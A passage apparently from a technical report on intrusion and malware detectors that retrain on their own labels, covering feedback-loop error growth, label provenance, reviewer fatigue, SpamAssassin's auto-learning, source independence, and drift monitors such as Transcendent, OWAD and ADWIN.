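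Reviewers make some errors because the data lack the evidence they need. In the ILAB project, the expert treated web, e-mail and name-lookup traffic as normal, because flow records do not contain the content that would reveal malicious activity inside an established connection. A reviewer with the same records would probably label the intruder's daily transfers normal too. Labeling more flow records would not help, because the reviewer needs other evidence, such as logs from the file server or a phone call to the account's owner.

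Showing reviewers the model's label first can save time, but may also lead them to accept it. Beaugnon and colleagues therefore designed ILAB's interface to suggest a family only for events that fit that family well, and not for uncertain events or outliers, where an unreliable suggestion might mislead the expert. They cite Baldridge and Palmer's (2009) research on annotating language data, but did not measure the effect on their own expert. Their rule is sensible, but it still shows reviewers the model's suggestion when the model is confident, and a detector that has trained on its own mistakes can be confident and wrong. It would be safer to record the reviewer's own judgement before showing the model's label.

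Fatigue is hard to notice because careless reviewing can look accurate. At a precision of 7.4%, an analyst who dismisses every alert unread is right 93% of the time, and one who does the same in an audit of unflagged flows is right 99.998% of the time. A company can test for this by mixing known attacks into the queue. If reviewers recognise only 70% of them, an audit of 300 events that finds no attacks puts the upper bound on the attack rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%, assuming that the planted attacks are as hard to recognise as real ones.

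These weaknesses reduce the correction share c in the illustrative model of error growth. If reviewers see a share r of the wrong "threat" labels before retraining and correct a share s of those they see, then

$$c = r\,s$$

The table uses the model's earlier starting value of 0.1% and a spread factor of 1.2. The values of r and s are invented.

| Share seen (r) | Share of those corrected (s) | c | Long-run false positive rate |
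|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.10% |
| 100% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.13% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.36% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.15 | keeps growing |

Missing a fifth of the errors does little harm when reviewers see every case. If they see only half the cases, a drop in s from 80% to 40%, whether from fatigue or deferring to the model, raises the long-run error rate sevenfold. This is because c is then close to 17%, the level below which errors grow without limit.

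An average correction rate can also conceal a systematic mistake. Reviewers who correct 80% of all false alarms may still misjudge the nightly backup every time, because the address is new to them and nobody has told them about the move. For the backup and everything that resembles it, c is zero. The IT department could help by telling reviewers about the move, but adding a second reviewer with the same information would not help.

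The model also doesn't account for correct labels that reviewers remove. An analyst who dismisses every alert unread achieves a perfect c of 1 by removing all the false labels, but also removes all 80 correct ones, so the next detector learns that those attacks are benign. Any evaluation of reviewers that uses c should therefore also measure how many real attacks they dismiss.

A reviewer's wrong label can last longer than a model's. ADAPT discards its pseudo-labels every month, and CITADEL recalculates them during training, but CITADEL keeps every human label permanently. Amalapuram and colleagues found that wrong labels did significant damage once they entered the store of old examples that SEED repeatedly trains on. Antivirus verdicts can take weeks or months to settle, so they tested waiting one, three and eleven months before adding new labels to the store.

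ILAB gives rare families up to 100 times the normal weight so that they still influence the classifier. This helps if the reviewer has discovered a new attack. But if the reviewer mistakes a backup for data theft and creates a new family for it, that one wrong label among 1,000 counts 40 times as much as a label from a family with 400 members. A second opinion is therefore most useful for the first member of any new family.

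## What does a record of each label's origin make possible?

A training set often stores a label as a single word. "Threat" then looks the same whether an analyst investigated the event for an hour or the detector flagged it without anyone looking. Label provenance is a record of who or what assigned each label, when, and on what evidence. For the first night of the backup, a minimal record might look like this, with invented entries:

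| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and label | Flow 48213, "threat" |
| Source | Anomaly detector |
| Model version | 1, trained on Monday |
| Evidence | Score 14, threshold 10; 400 gigabytes to a new address |
| Time | Tuesday, 03:00 |
| Reviewer | None |
| Expiry | After seven days, unless a reviewer confirms the label |

If a reviewer later corrects the label, the company should add a second entry and keep the first, so that it can tell which models trained on the wrong label. To do this, it also needs a list of the labels each model version used.

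The record doesn't make any label more accurate, but it lets the company treat labels differently according to their source. Some of these uses have better evidence behind them than others:

| Use of the record | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Giving machine labels less weight | Measured on photographs; also part of MORPH, the malware detector that improved with retraining |
| Keeping a model's verdict out of its own training data | In use in a mail filter, whose documentation gives no measurements |
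| Letting unconfirmed labels lapse | Part of ADAPT, but not compared with keeping them |
| Finding what came from a bad label | Recommended |
| Restoring an earlier model | Recommended; Kloft and Laskov's limit on poisoning with a false-alarm cap assumes it |

### Less weight and a shorter life for machine labels

In an earlier example, 500 verified attacks were soon outnumbered by 32,400 machine labels in the "threat" class. If the record shows which labels are which, training can multiply the loss on each machine label by a weight w. To give the verified labels a share s of the total weight, with N_l verified labels and N_u machine labels, the weight must be

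$$w = \frac{N_l\,(1-s)}{N_u\,s}$$

For an equal split, w is 500/32,400, or about 0.015. The best evidence for this kind of rebalancing is Arazo and colleagues' experiment with photographs, in which requiring a minimum number of true labels in every batch reduced the error. MORPH also gives the two groups equal influence, but the test of its retraining did not separate the effect of this precaution from that of the others.

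The low weight applies to correct machine labels too. If the detector flags 80 flows from a new kind of attack, together they count for about as much as 1.2 verified examples. If a reviewer confirms ten of them, the 80 flows count for about 11. The detector therefore learns slowly about anything new until someone reviews it.

An expiry date limits how long a wrong label can do harm. The illustrative model of error growth assumed that each label affects one round of training. If it affects k rounds instead, and causes g new false flags in each of them, the long-run false positive rate becomes

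$$e^{*} = \frac{e(0)}{1-k\,g\,(1-c)}$$

With a starting rate of 0.1%, a g of 0.3 and no corrections, the rate settles at 0.14% if labels last one round, 0.25% if they last two and 1% if they last three. If they last four, it grows without limit.

A simple expiry date doesn't work for the backup, because it runs every night and the detector labels it again each time, so one label is always less than seven days old. Expiry works only if repeats of an unconfirmed event keep the date of the first label. Correct labels expire too, so a company that reviews nothing would also lose the labels on the 80 attack flows that the detector finds each day.

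### How SpamAssassin keeps its filter's opinion out of the training data

SpamAssassin is an open-source mail filter that labels some of its own training data. It gives each message points according to a large set of rules, and by default treats a message with five points or more as spam. Some of the points can come from a Bayesian filter, a classifier that learns which words are typical of spam and which of legitimate mail. With automatic learning switched on, SpamAssassin trains this classifier without asking the user:

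1. It calculates a separate score for learning, which leaves out the Bayesian filter's points, the user's own settings and any rule marked as unsuitable for learning.
2. If this score is below 0.1, the message becomes an example of legitimate mail.
3. If it is above 12.0, the message becomes an example of spam, provided that at least three points come from the header (the part with the sender and the route) and at least three from the body.
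4. Otherwise, the classifier learns nothing from the message.

Suppose a newsletter gets nine points from the rules and 3.5 from the Bayesian filter, which has wrongly learned to associate the newsletter's wording with spam. The total of 12.5 is above the learning threshold, but only the nine points count for learning, so the newsletter stays out of the training data. (This example ignores that the rules may carry different point values in the learning score.) If the 3.5 points counted, the newsletter would become a training example of spam, and the filter would be more certain that the next issue was spam. The filter's 3.5 points could still push a harmless message with only three points from the rules over the five-point limit for spam, but that mistake can't produce a training label. In the illustrative model, g is zero for errors that start in the filter.

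Requiring evidence from both the header and the body guards against a different error. A faulty rule that gives 12 points for a phrase in the body can't create a spam label alone, because none of the points come from the header. Rules that their developers consider extremely safe can override this requirement, but the threshold still can't go below six points.

Errors in the rules still reach the Bayesian filter's training data. Spam that triggers no rules scores below 0.1 and becomes an example of legitimate mail, just as a missed attack enters a profile of normal traffic. But the rules don't learn from the filter, so what the filter learns doesn't raise their error rate.

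An optional setting trains the filter only on messages where it disagrees with the learning score. According to the documentation, this usually works very well. It also keeps the database smaller, but it makes the rules' mistakes a larger share of the new training data. Suppose the rules misclassify 1% of the messages that qualify for learning, the filter misclassifies 5%, and their errors are independent. They then disagree on about 5.9% of the messages. Training only on those messages hardly changes the number of wrong labels, but raises their share of the new training data from 1% to 16%.

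An intrusion detector could copy the mail filter's design by letting signatures and lists of hostile addresses label the traffic used to train a classifier. But an attack that only the classifier recognises would then never enter the training data as an attack. Network traffic also has no equivalent of mail recipients, who see many of the filter's mistakes and can correct them.

### Tracing a bad label and going back

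Suppose the IT department explains the backup a week after the first alert. By then, six daily versions of the detector have trained on at least one of its labels. If they flagged 1,080 flows a day, they have assigned about 6,500 "threat" labels, and according to the record, all of them descend from the bad label.

Most of those labels would have been the same anyway. To find the ones that depend on the backup, the company can retrain the first affected version without it, relabel that day's traffic, and then do the same for each later version. It should review any label that changes. These should include the labels on the evening video transfers from the design department. Training often starts from a random state, which will change some labels by chance, so the company should use the same starting state each time or repeat the comparison.

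Restoring an earlier model is quicker but solves less. Version 1 had not learned from the backup, but it was the version that flagged the backup and would do so again the next night. The company would still have to add the corrected label and retrain. It would also lose a week of useful adaptation unless it added back the labels reviewers have confirmed. If an intruder has been copying files unnoticed, the company may not know which version was the last clean one.

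*CARAVAN* (Zhang, Imran and colleagues, 2024) describes a network system that retrains on labels from outside sources. The paper points out that poisoned traffic would require restoring a model to a good earlier state, but leaves the method to future research.

### Which sources can correct the detector?

A label helps correct a detector only if its source can be right where the detector is wrong. The table ranks common sources from least to most independent of the detector, based on judgement rather than measurement.

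| Source | What it shares with the detector | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Everything | Hardly any |
| Another model on the same features | The features, and usually the original labels | Quirks of one model |
| A language model reading the same record | The record, and any labelled examples in its instructions | Those that general knowledge can expose |
| Rules and lists of hostile addresses | Some of the evidence, but not what the detector has learned | Mistakes about known attacks and addresses |
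| A sandbox or an instrumented copy of the program | The event itself | Mistakes about what the event does |
| An analyst with separate evidence | Very little | Mistakes about permission and intent |

The same source can be more or less independent of the detector. Rules are much less independent if they supplied the detector's first labels. An analyst who sees only the flow record and the model's suggestion may do little more than repeat the model, so the record needs a field for evidence as well as one for the source. An independent source can also be unreliable, such as a list of hostile addresses that nobody has updated for a year.

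#### A detector that learns from its own last stage

*Enhanced Meta-IDS* (Niknami, Mahzoon and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to label data for two others. The first stage, a simple model, checks a few features and lets most benign traffic through. Suspicious or uncertain flows go to a second, more detailed model, and those that remain uncertain go to a large neural network that uses all the features. After each batch of traffic, the system retrains the two smaller models on the flows they were least confident about, using the large network's labels.

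The researchers tested this on CICIDS2017, the collection of staged attacks. With ten features in the first stage and 30 in the second, accuracy stayed around 80% without feedback. When each smaller model retrained on 200 flows after every batch, accuracy rose to nearly 95% by the fifth batch.

The gain was much smaller when the system already sent more traffic to the large network. With both confidence thresholds raised to 0.9, the version with fewer features had an average accuracy of 94% without feedback and 95% with it. The feedback also reduced average computing time from 9.85 to 8.01 seconds. The feedback seems mainly to teach the smaller models to imitate the large network, which saves time but doesn't make the large network's own verdicts more accurate.

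The large network doesn't retrain on its own labels, so this loop can't make it worse. But the smaller models can inherit its errors, and the researchers did not test how much wrong labels from the last stage would harm them. They also reused the same million test records to simulate a larger volume of traffic, so later batches contained little that was new. The design also has one-sided feedback, because an attack that the first stage confidently classifies as benign never reaches the large network.

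#### Caravan and labels from a language model

Zhang and colleagues designed Caravan for small neural networks that classify traffic at full speed inside network equipment. Slower sources label samples of the traffic in the background, and the small network retrains on those labels. Caravan can take a majority vote between several sources, but the main experiments used one source for each dataset. The labels came from a larger neural network for CICIDS2017, from GPT-4 for UNSW-NB15, and from a list of known devices for a third dataset, where each label was a type of device.

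The labels from the larger network and from GPT-4 had F1 scores of only about 70 to 80 on a small trial set, but retraining with Caravan still improved the models' F1 scores by an average of 30.3% across the three applications, compared with never retraining. The larger network's labels gave results within 0.4% to 2.1% of those from true labels, while the gap for GPT-4 was as large as 11%.

Noisy labels probably did little harm here because the errors came from outside the small network and didn't depend on its earlier mistakes, so they had no particular tendency to reinforce them. The conditions were also favourable. The larger network had trained on other parts of CICIDS2017, so it had probably seen the attacks that were new to the small one, and GPT-4 received 10 to 20 correctly labelled flows as examples. When Zhang and colleagues varied the accuracy of the labels, retraining helped less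 as accuracy fell and sometimes made the model worse.

Labelling everything with GPT-4 was too expensive. The researchers estimated a cost of up to $144 an hour for one version, at one request a second and 1,000 tokens (units of text) per request. They therefore asked it to write its reasoning as a short program, which labelled the next few batches without further requests. Calling GPT-4 only for every fourth, seventh or tenth batch saved 65.4% of the tokens on average, with nearly the same benefit. But the programs soon became outdated, especially when a new kind of traffic arrived. This is good evidence that labelling rules should have an expiry date, and it suggests that they should expire early if the traffic changes.

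Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the gap to true labels may now be smaller. It may still be large on some data, since language models' precision in HIDBench dropped sharply on a harder collection. A better model also can't recover facts that the flow record lacks, such as whether the IT department ordered a transfer.

#### Running the suspicious request to see what it does

*Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that tests an anomaly detector's alerts by running each flagged request in a "shadow", a copy of the protected program with extra checks built in. If the request tries to write outside the memory reserved for it, the shadow detects an attack, undoes any changes and has a filter block further attempts. If the shadow detects no attack, the user gets a normal answer slightly later than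 usual.

One of the detectors in the prototype looks for long runs of bytes that would be valid machine instructions. Harmless data sometimes contain such runs by accident. The shadow doesn't look for them, so it can clear a request that the detector flagged only because of such a run.

The shadow server is also much faster than a person. The shadow version of the Apache web server handled about 1,300 requests a second. When tuned for high sensitivity, the detectors produced at most 0.5 false alarms a minute, or 720 a day, so the shadow could check a day's false alarms in under a second.

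The prototype detects only memory violations. An intruder who downloads files with a stolen password causes none, so the shadow would pass the download as harmless. The shadow also receives only what the detector has flagged, so it can't find attacks the detector missed.

Anagnostakis and colleagues suggest retraining the anomaly detector on the shadow's labels, but they did not evaluate this. They warn that an attacker could exploit it by sending many harmless requests that look suspicious. The shadow would correctly label them benign, retraining would make the detector less sensitive, and the attacker would then send the real attack. A record of only each label's source would not reveal the problem, because the labels are all correct and the attacker has influenced only which events the detector learns from. A record that also includes each request's sender might show that a few addresses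 had supplied most of the new benign examples.

### When agreement between sources means little

As with spoofed antivirus verdicts, agreement between several sources adds little if they make the same mistakes. Even a small overlap matters. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is an attack, and that each of three sources flags 80% of attacks and 1% of benign events. If one source flags an event, the probability that it is an attack is 0.8%. If all three flag it, the probability depends on how their false alarms are related:

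| Relationship between the sources | Probability of an attack if all three agree |
|---|---|
| False alarms are independent | 98% |
| A tenth of each source's false alarms have a cause common to all three | 4.9% |
| All three always give the same verdict | 0.8% |

In the middle row, nine out of ten false alarms are still unrelated, and the other tenth share a common cause. Independent sources almost never raise the same false alarm, so nearly every false alarm that all three sources raise comes from the common cause.

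Antivirus products are the best-studied example. Some products on VirusTotal clearly don't give independent verdicts. ZoneAlarm, for instance, has used Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast merged in 2016. Researchers also commonly assumed that smaller vendors copy the verdicts of leading ones.

Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) examined this assumption in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, using 25 million VirusTotal reports from more than a decade. They found that direct influences such as copying explain less of the similarity between products than people had thought. Products may also be similar because they share a list of known malware or treat any disguised program code as suspicious.

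A weakness that voters share distorts a vote count as much as copying does. The remedy still depends on the cause, because removing known copiers from the count would leave the other similarities in place.

Joyce and colleagues also found that the relationships between products change a lot over time. A company therefore can't rely for years on one list of independent products. It would do better to record each product's verdict and version separately, so it can recount the votes when two products turn out to be related.

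### Treating unflagged events as unlabelled

Most records have entries only for events that a person or tool labelled. All other events, including missed attacks, are usually treated as benign. *Risks of Using Network Intrusion Detection Systems as a Source of Training* (2026) discusses positive-unlabelled learning as a remedy. This method uses confirmed attacks as positive examples and treats all other events as unlabelled rather than benign.

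The simplest version first trains a model to predict whether an event has a confirmed label. Let c_p be the share of all attacks that end up with one. If confirmed attacks are a random sample of all attacks, then

$$P(\text{attack}\mid x) = \frac{P(\text{confirmed}\mid x)}{c_p}$$

In the base-rate example, the detector catches 80 of 100 attack flows. If reviewers confirm all 80, c_p is 0.8. If 50 flows a day look alike and reviewers confirm ten of them as attacks, the confirmed share is 20%, and the estimated probability of an attack is 20%/0.8, or 25%. That gives an estimated 12.5 attacks among the 50 flows, so two or three of the 40 unlabelled flows are probably attacks too, although ordinary training would count all 40 as benign.

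The random-sample condition is hard to meet because a detector catches conspicuous attacks more often than quiet ones. The intruder's small daily transfers never set off an alert, so their confirmed share is zero, and dividing by 0.8 leaves it at zero. Positive-unlabelled learning can find missed attacks that resemble known ones, but to find other kinds the company still needs audit samples or outside evidence.

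The method also needs correct positive labels and an estimate of c_p. Without review, most of the positive labels in the base-rate example would be false alarms. The company could estimate c_p by planting known attacks in the traffic and counting how many receive a confirmed label, but the estimate would apply only to attacks like those it planted.

Caravan applies a simpler form of the same idea. When its labels come from a list of hostile addresses, it labels only traffic from those addresses and leaves the rest unlabelled. In the experiment with device types, the list could identify only about 10% of the flows, yet retraining came within 0.5% to 1.8% of the result with true labels. The researchers had created much of the gap in the list's coverage by changing the addresses of some flows, so the unlabelled traffic was probably similar to the labelled traffic. Attacks from unlisted addresses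 may be quite different from attacks from listed ones.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. They advise organisations to obtain data from reliable sources, track its origin, check that nobody has altered it, and digitally sign approved changes. They also recommend keeping a signed record of the data's origins, in which entries can be added but not changed.

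The guidance isn't binding, and much of it concerns tampering. A digital signature on the backup's label would prove that nobody had altered the label since the detector assigned it, but the label would still be wrong. The advice to track origins is more useful for self-labelling, provided that the record shows whether a detector or a reviewer assigned each label.

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they are put into service. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The article doesn't require a record of each label's origin, but a company would find it hard to show that it had dealt with a loop if it couldn't tell which training labels came from the system.

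Most intrusion detectors probably fall outside this rule. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A product that also evaluates employees' behaviour at work could count as high-risk under a different entry. The duty applies to the listed uses from 2 December 2027.

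## Can drift monitoring reveal that a detector is learning from its errors?

A drift monitor compares a detector's recent data or behaviour with that from an earlier period and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Whether it raises an alarm when a detector is learning from its own errors depends on what it measures. It can measure the incoming traffic, the model's outputs, or the model's errors against ground truth.

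| What the monitor measures | Where it needs true labels | What it reacts to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Nowhere | Any change in traffic, harmless or not | Wrong labels on unchanged traffic |
| Outputs | In the reference data | Changes in scores, confidence or the number of alerts | Errors that the model makes with its usual confidence |
| Errors | For every case it counts | More frequent errors | Almost everything, if the detector supplies the labels |

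### Comparing this week's traffic with last month's

Suppose that 70% of a company's flows last month were small, 25% medium and 5% large, and that this week the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. An input monitor can measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p_i for the share of type i now and q_i for its earlier share, this is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

D is 0 if nothing has changed, and about 0.07 here. A permutation test shows whether chance could explain this value. The monitor pools the flows from both periods, splits them at random many times into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates D for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a D as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. On a network with a million flows a day, even a trivial change is statistically significant, so the company must also decide how large a change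 matters.

Another input monitor, ADWIN-U, described in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026), condenses the traffic further. It reduces each batch to a single number, such as the mean or variance of its features, and checks that number for changes.

None of these methods can show whether a change is harmful. In the Kyoto University traffic, UDP, a simple protocol for sending data, accounted for about 1% of flows from 2006 to 2010, under 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and over 85% in 2014 and 2015. Any input monitor would raise an alarm at that jump, as it would at the move of the nightly backup, but someone would still have to find the cause.

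Input monitors also miss errors that arise without any change in traffic. In the earlier example of a detector that retrains only on flows it did not flag, false alarms increase every round, but D stays near zero because the traffic does not change.

The reference period also matters. If large transfers grow by 1% a week, a comparison with the previous week may never raise an alarm, even though they grow by 68% over a year. A comparison with a fixed period would reveal the growth, but it would also raise more alarms about harmless changes as that period gets older.

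### Transcendent and the rejection of unfamiliar cases

A monitor of outputs can examine each prediction separately. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, present Transcendent, a system that rejects a malware classifier's prediction if the file fits its predicted class poorly. The simplest version works like this:

1. The developers train the classifier on part of the labelled data and keep the rest as a calibration set.
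2. They give each calibration file a nonconformity score for how poorly it fits its class. With a linear classifier, files near the boundary between the classes get high scores, and files far from it get low ones.
3. The classifier predicts the class of a new file, and Transcendent calculates the file's score, α*.
4. Transcendent calculates the share of calibration files in that class that fit at least as poorly. With S for the set of their scores, this share is

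$$p = \frac{|\{\alpha \in S : \alpha \ge \alpha^{*}\}|}{|S|}$$

5. If p is below the threshold for that class, Transcendent rejects the prediction and sets the file aside, for example for an analyst.

Suppose the classifier calls a new file benign. If 30 of 1,000 benign calibration files fit the benign class at least as poorly as the new file does, its p-value is 0.03. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on the accepted calibration files while rejecting fewer than 15% of all calibration files.

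The system was trained and calibrated on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. The table summarises F1 scores over those 48 months. In the version with ten calibration sets, each part of the training data serves as the calibration set once, and ten classifiers vote on whether to accept a prediction.

| Basis for rejection | No rejection | Accepted predictions | Rejected predictions |
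|---|---|---|---|
| p, one calibration set | 44.0 | 76.2 | 0 |
| p, ten calibration sets | 48.3 | 95.0 | 6.4 |
| Classifier's own probability, one set | 40.5 | 38.8 | 42.6 |
| Classifier's own probability, ten sets | 45.5 | 53.2 | 41.0 |

Rejecting predictions with a low probability helped little or not at all, which fits the earlier evidence that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. Using the value p worked much better. The F1 score of 0 shows that the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware. F1 ignores correctly classified benign apps, so some of the rejected benign apps may have had the right label, although the researchers conclude that every rejected prediction would have been wrong.

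The share of rejected files rose each year, and Barbero and colleagues recommend treating such a rise as a sign that the classifier is ageing. Their system set aside an average of about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 that Miller and others estimate a company can label.

A self-labelling detector could undermine this method by adding examples it has labelled itself to the calibration set. The intruder's daily transfers would then be among the "benign" examples, and each new transfer would fit them well. The score can also be misleading. In the earlier example of logistic regression, the 400-gigabyte backup lies extremely far on the attack side of the boundary. A score based on distance from the boundary would make it one of the most typical attacks, with p close to 1, while one based on distance from the centre of the attack class would show how unusual it is.

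### OWAD and shifts in what counts as normal

Transcendent was built for classifiers with labelled classes, but many intrusion detectors learn only from normal data. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OWAD for these detectors. Mousavipour and colleagues later compared NetSight with OWAD.

OWAD converts each score into a rank among events known to be normal. A rank of 0.8 means that 80% of those events look less normal than this one. OWAD then compares the distribution of ranks in old and new data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a permutation test. If the distribution has shifted, OWAD looks for a small set of new events that accounts for the change. An analyst labels these events and removes any attacks. OWAD then updates the model, penalising changes to the parts that matter for old behaviour that is still normal.

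Han and colleagues tried it on logs from the control systems of a Chinese power grid. The table gives false alarms on three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, never updated | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | – |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

OWAD detected a shift on devices B and C, with harmless causes in both cases. On B, the number of users and the use of file transfers had changed, and on C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. Labelling about 200 log entries for one device took an operator half an hour.

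On device A, false alarms rose more than fivefold, but OWAD detected no significant shift. The increase may have been too small a share of the logs to change the overall distribution. The trial had no known attacks, so it couldn't show whether updating made the detector miss more attacks. Han and colleagues left the effects of wrong labels and deliberate attacks on OWAD to future research.

### ADWIN and the error rate

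If true labels are available, a monitor can measure errors directly. A widely used method is ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent results and adjusts the window's length to the rate of change. In the software library scikit-multiflow, a result is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong (documentation page *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*).

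ADWIN tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, it reports a change and drops the older results. In the simplest version, the difference has to exceed

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

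where δ limits the rate of false alarms. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, and δ is 0.002. With 1,000 results in each part, ε is 12.3 percentage points, so ADWIN reports nothing. With 2,000 in each part, ε is 8.9 points, and it reports the fall.

Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on how often ADWIN raises a false alarm or misses a change. These guarantees apply to the numbers ADWIN receives and do not cover whether a result recorded as "correct" was correct.

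### When the detector marks its own work

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts in its first week, and 400 of them are attacks. After two months of training on its own labels, it raises 2,000 alerts a week, but still only 400 of them are attacks.

| | First week | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attacks among them | 400 | 400 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Error rate among alerts, against true labels | 60% | 80% |
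| Error rate among alerts, against the detector's own labels | 0% | 0% |

The last row is zero by construction. With ŷ for the detector's prediction, y for the true label and ỹ for the label in the training data, the company wants to know the true error rate, but the monitor calculates a different quantity:

$$\text{true error} = P(\hat{y}\neq y), \qquad \text{measured error} = P(\hat{y}\neq\tilde{y})$$

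If the detector supplies the label, ỹ equals ŷ, so ADWIN receives only ones and never raises an alarm, however many of the alerts are false. If the company has the latest model relabel old events, a few labels will differ from the original predictions. The monitor then measures how quickly the model's predictions are changing, and they can change slowly even while precision is collapsing.

A few true labels help much less when they are mixed with the detector's own. Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of alerts, and the error rate among those alerts rises from 60% to 80%. If the detector's own labels stand for the rest, the measured error rate over all alerts rises only from 3% to 4%. With δ at 0.002, ADWIN would need about 205,000 alerts on each side of the change to detect that rise. If it received only the reviewed alerts, it would need about 350 on each side. A company should therefore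 keep reviewers' labels separate and give the error monitor only those.

It also matters which events reviewers check. *Managing Concept Drift in Online Intrusion Detection Systems with Active Learning* (Camarda, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) describes a network detector that asks an expert to label its most uncertain records and retrains only if its accuracy on them falls below a threshold. Because a person supplies these labels, they don't depend on the detector's own judgments. But accuracy on uncertain records may differ from accuracy on all traffic, and the expert would probably never see the backup that the classifier rates 97% likely to be an attack, because the classifier isn't uncertain about it.

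Even with true labels, one summary score can hide a serious change. In *Behavioral instability in anomaly-based intrusion detection systems under concept drift*, Rasheed and Alobaedy (2026) tested anomaly detectors on three datasets over time and found that overall performance could look fine while a detector had stopped flagging attacks or had become far too sensitive. Tracking false alarms and missed attacks separately is safer.

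### Checks that the detector cannot influence

A company can avoid the self-agreement problem by testing each new version of the detector, before putting it into use, on a labelled set of events that never enters the training data. Since the events stay the same, a change in the results must come from the model. The set has to be fairly large to reveal small changes. With 9,000 verified benign flows, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the number of false alarms from about nine to about 18. With 1,000 flows, the number would increase from about one to about two.

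Such a set becomes outdated. One assembled before the backup moved would not show that the detector now flags the backup. Adding newly verified events solves this, but the company should still report results on the original events separately. It should also not use the set to choose settings, or the detector will gradually become fitted to it.

Another check is to keep a frozen copy of an early model and run it on current traffic alongside the latest one. Suppose the frozen model flags 1,000 flows in a week, the latest flags 2,000, and both flag the same 950. Then 1,050 flags are new, and 50 have disappeared. Reviewers could check all 50 of the lost flags and a random 50 of the new ones. If most of the new flags are false, retraining has probably added false alarms. If some of the lost ones are attacks, retraining has made the detector miss them.

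Flags that only the frozen copy raises are especially useful because reviewers who see only current alerts would never encounter them. For example, the frozen copy would still flag the intruder's larger transfers, which the retrained model has learned to accept. It would miss the smaller transfers, which even the original model let through. The frozen copy also becomes outdated, so disagreement is a reason to investigate, not proof that the latest model is wrong.

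The most direct check on precision is a weekly audit of alerts that reviewers draw at random and judge without seeing the model's explanation. If precision falls from p₁ to p₂ and reviewers check n alerts in each of two weeks, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Auditing 100 alerts a week takes 50 minutes at half a minute per alert. With that sample, a fall from 40% to 20% has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so the fall is about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. A fall from 40% to 35% is much harder to detect. Reaching three standard errors would require about 1,700 alerts from before the change and another 1,700 from after it.

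The calculation assumes that the sampled alerts are independent. If one backup job causes 30 of the 100 alerts, the sample contains much less information than 100 independent alerts would, so the company should group alerts with the same cause before sampling.

Precision can also fall because there are fewer attacks. If the detector still raises 600 false alarms a week, but the number of attacks it catches drops from 400 to 150, precision falls from 40% to 20% although the detector has not got worse. Reviewers can distinguish this from a worsening detector by estimating the number of false alarms, which is the share of false alerts in the sample multiplied by the total number of alerts. The estimate is 600 in the quiet week and 1,600 in the self-labelling example. Neither precision nor this estimate measures missed attacks, for which reviewers need a sample of unflagged events that takes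 far more work to obtain.

### What can an explanation of the decline show?

An alarm does not show why performance has declined. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) investigated the causes using the same Android apps as Barbero and colleagues. They kept the five largest malware families and trained a classifier on the first six months. For each later month, they trained a second classifier, which they called an oracle, on the same data plus half of that month's apps with their true labels. They compared the two classifiers on the other half. A widening gap in performance meant that the original classifier lacked something it could have learned from recent data.

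Most of the decline during the three months in which the gap grew fastest came from two malware families, Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua was absent from the first six months, and adding examples of it to the training data restored much of the performance. Airpush was present from the start but changed over time. A classifier trained only on early Airpush apps and benign apps recognised 51% of the later Airpush apps, while the same test for another family, Revmob, gave 100%.

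Benign apps contributed little to the decline. An oracle that received only the new month's malware did almost as well as one that also received its benign apps. In the power-grid trial, however, harmless changes caused the surge in false alarms, so a network team shouldn't assume that drift comes mainly from attackers.

Chow and colleagues also compared the features the classifiers relied on. The oracle gave a lot of weight to the web address of Google Tag Manager, a legitimate tracking tool, when recognising Dnotua. The address appears in 89% of Dnotua apps but also in nearly 40% of benign ones. A similar analysis of the backup's flags would show that the detector had come to treat transfer size and time of day as evidence of an attack, which an analyst could recognise as a mistake.

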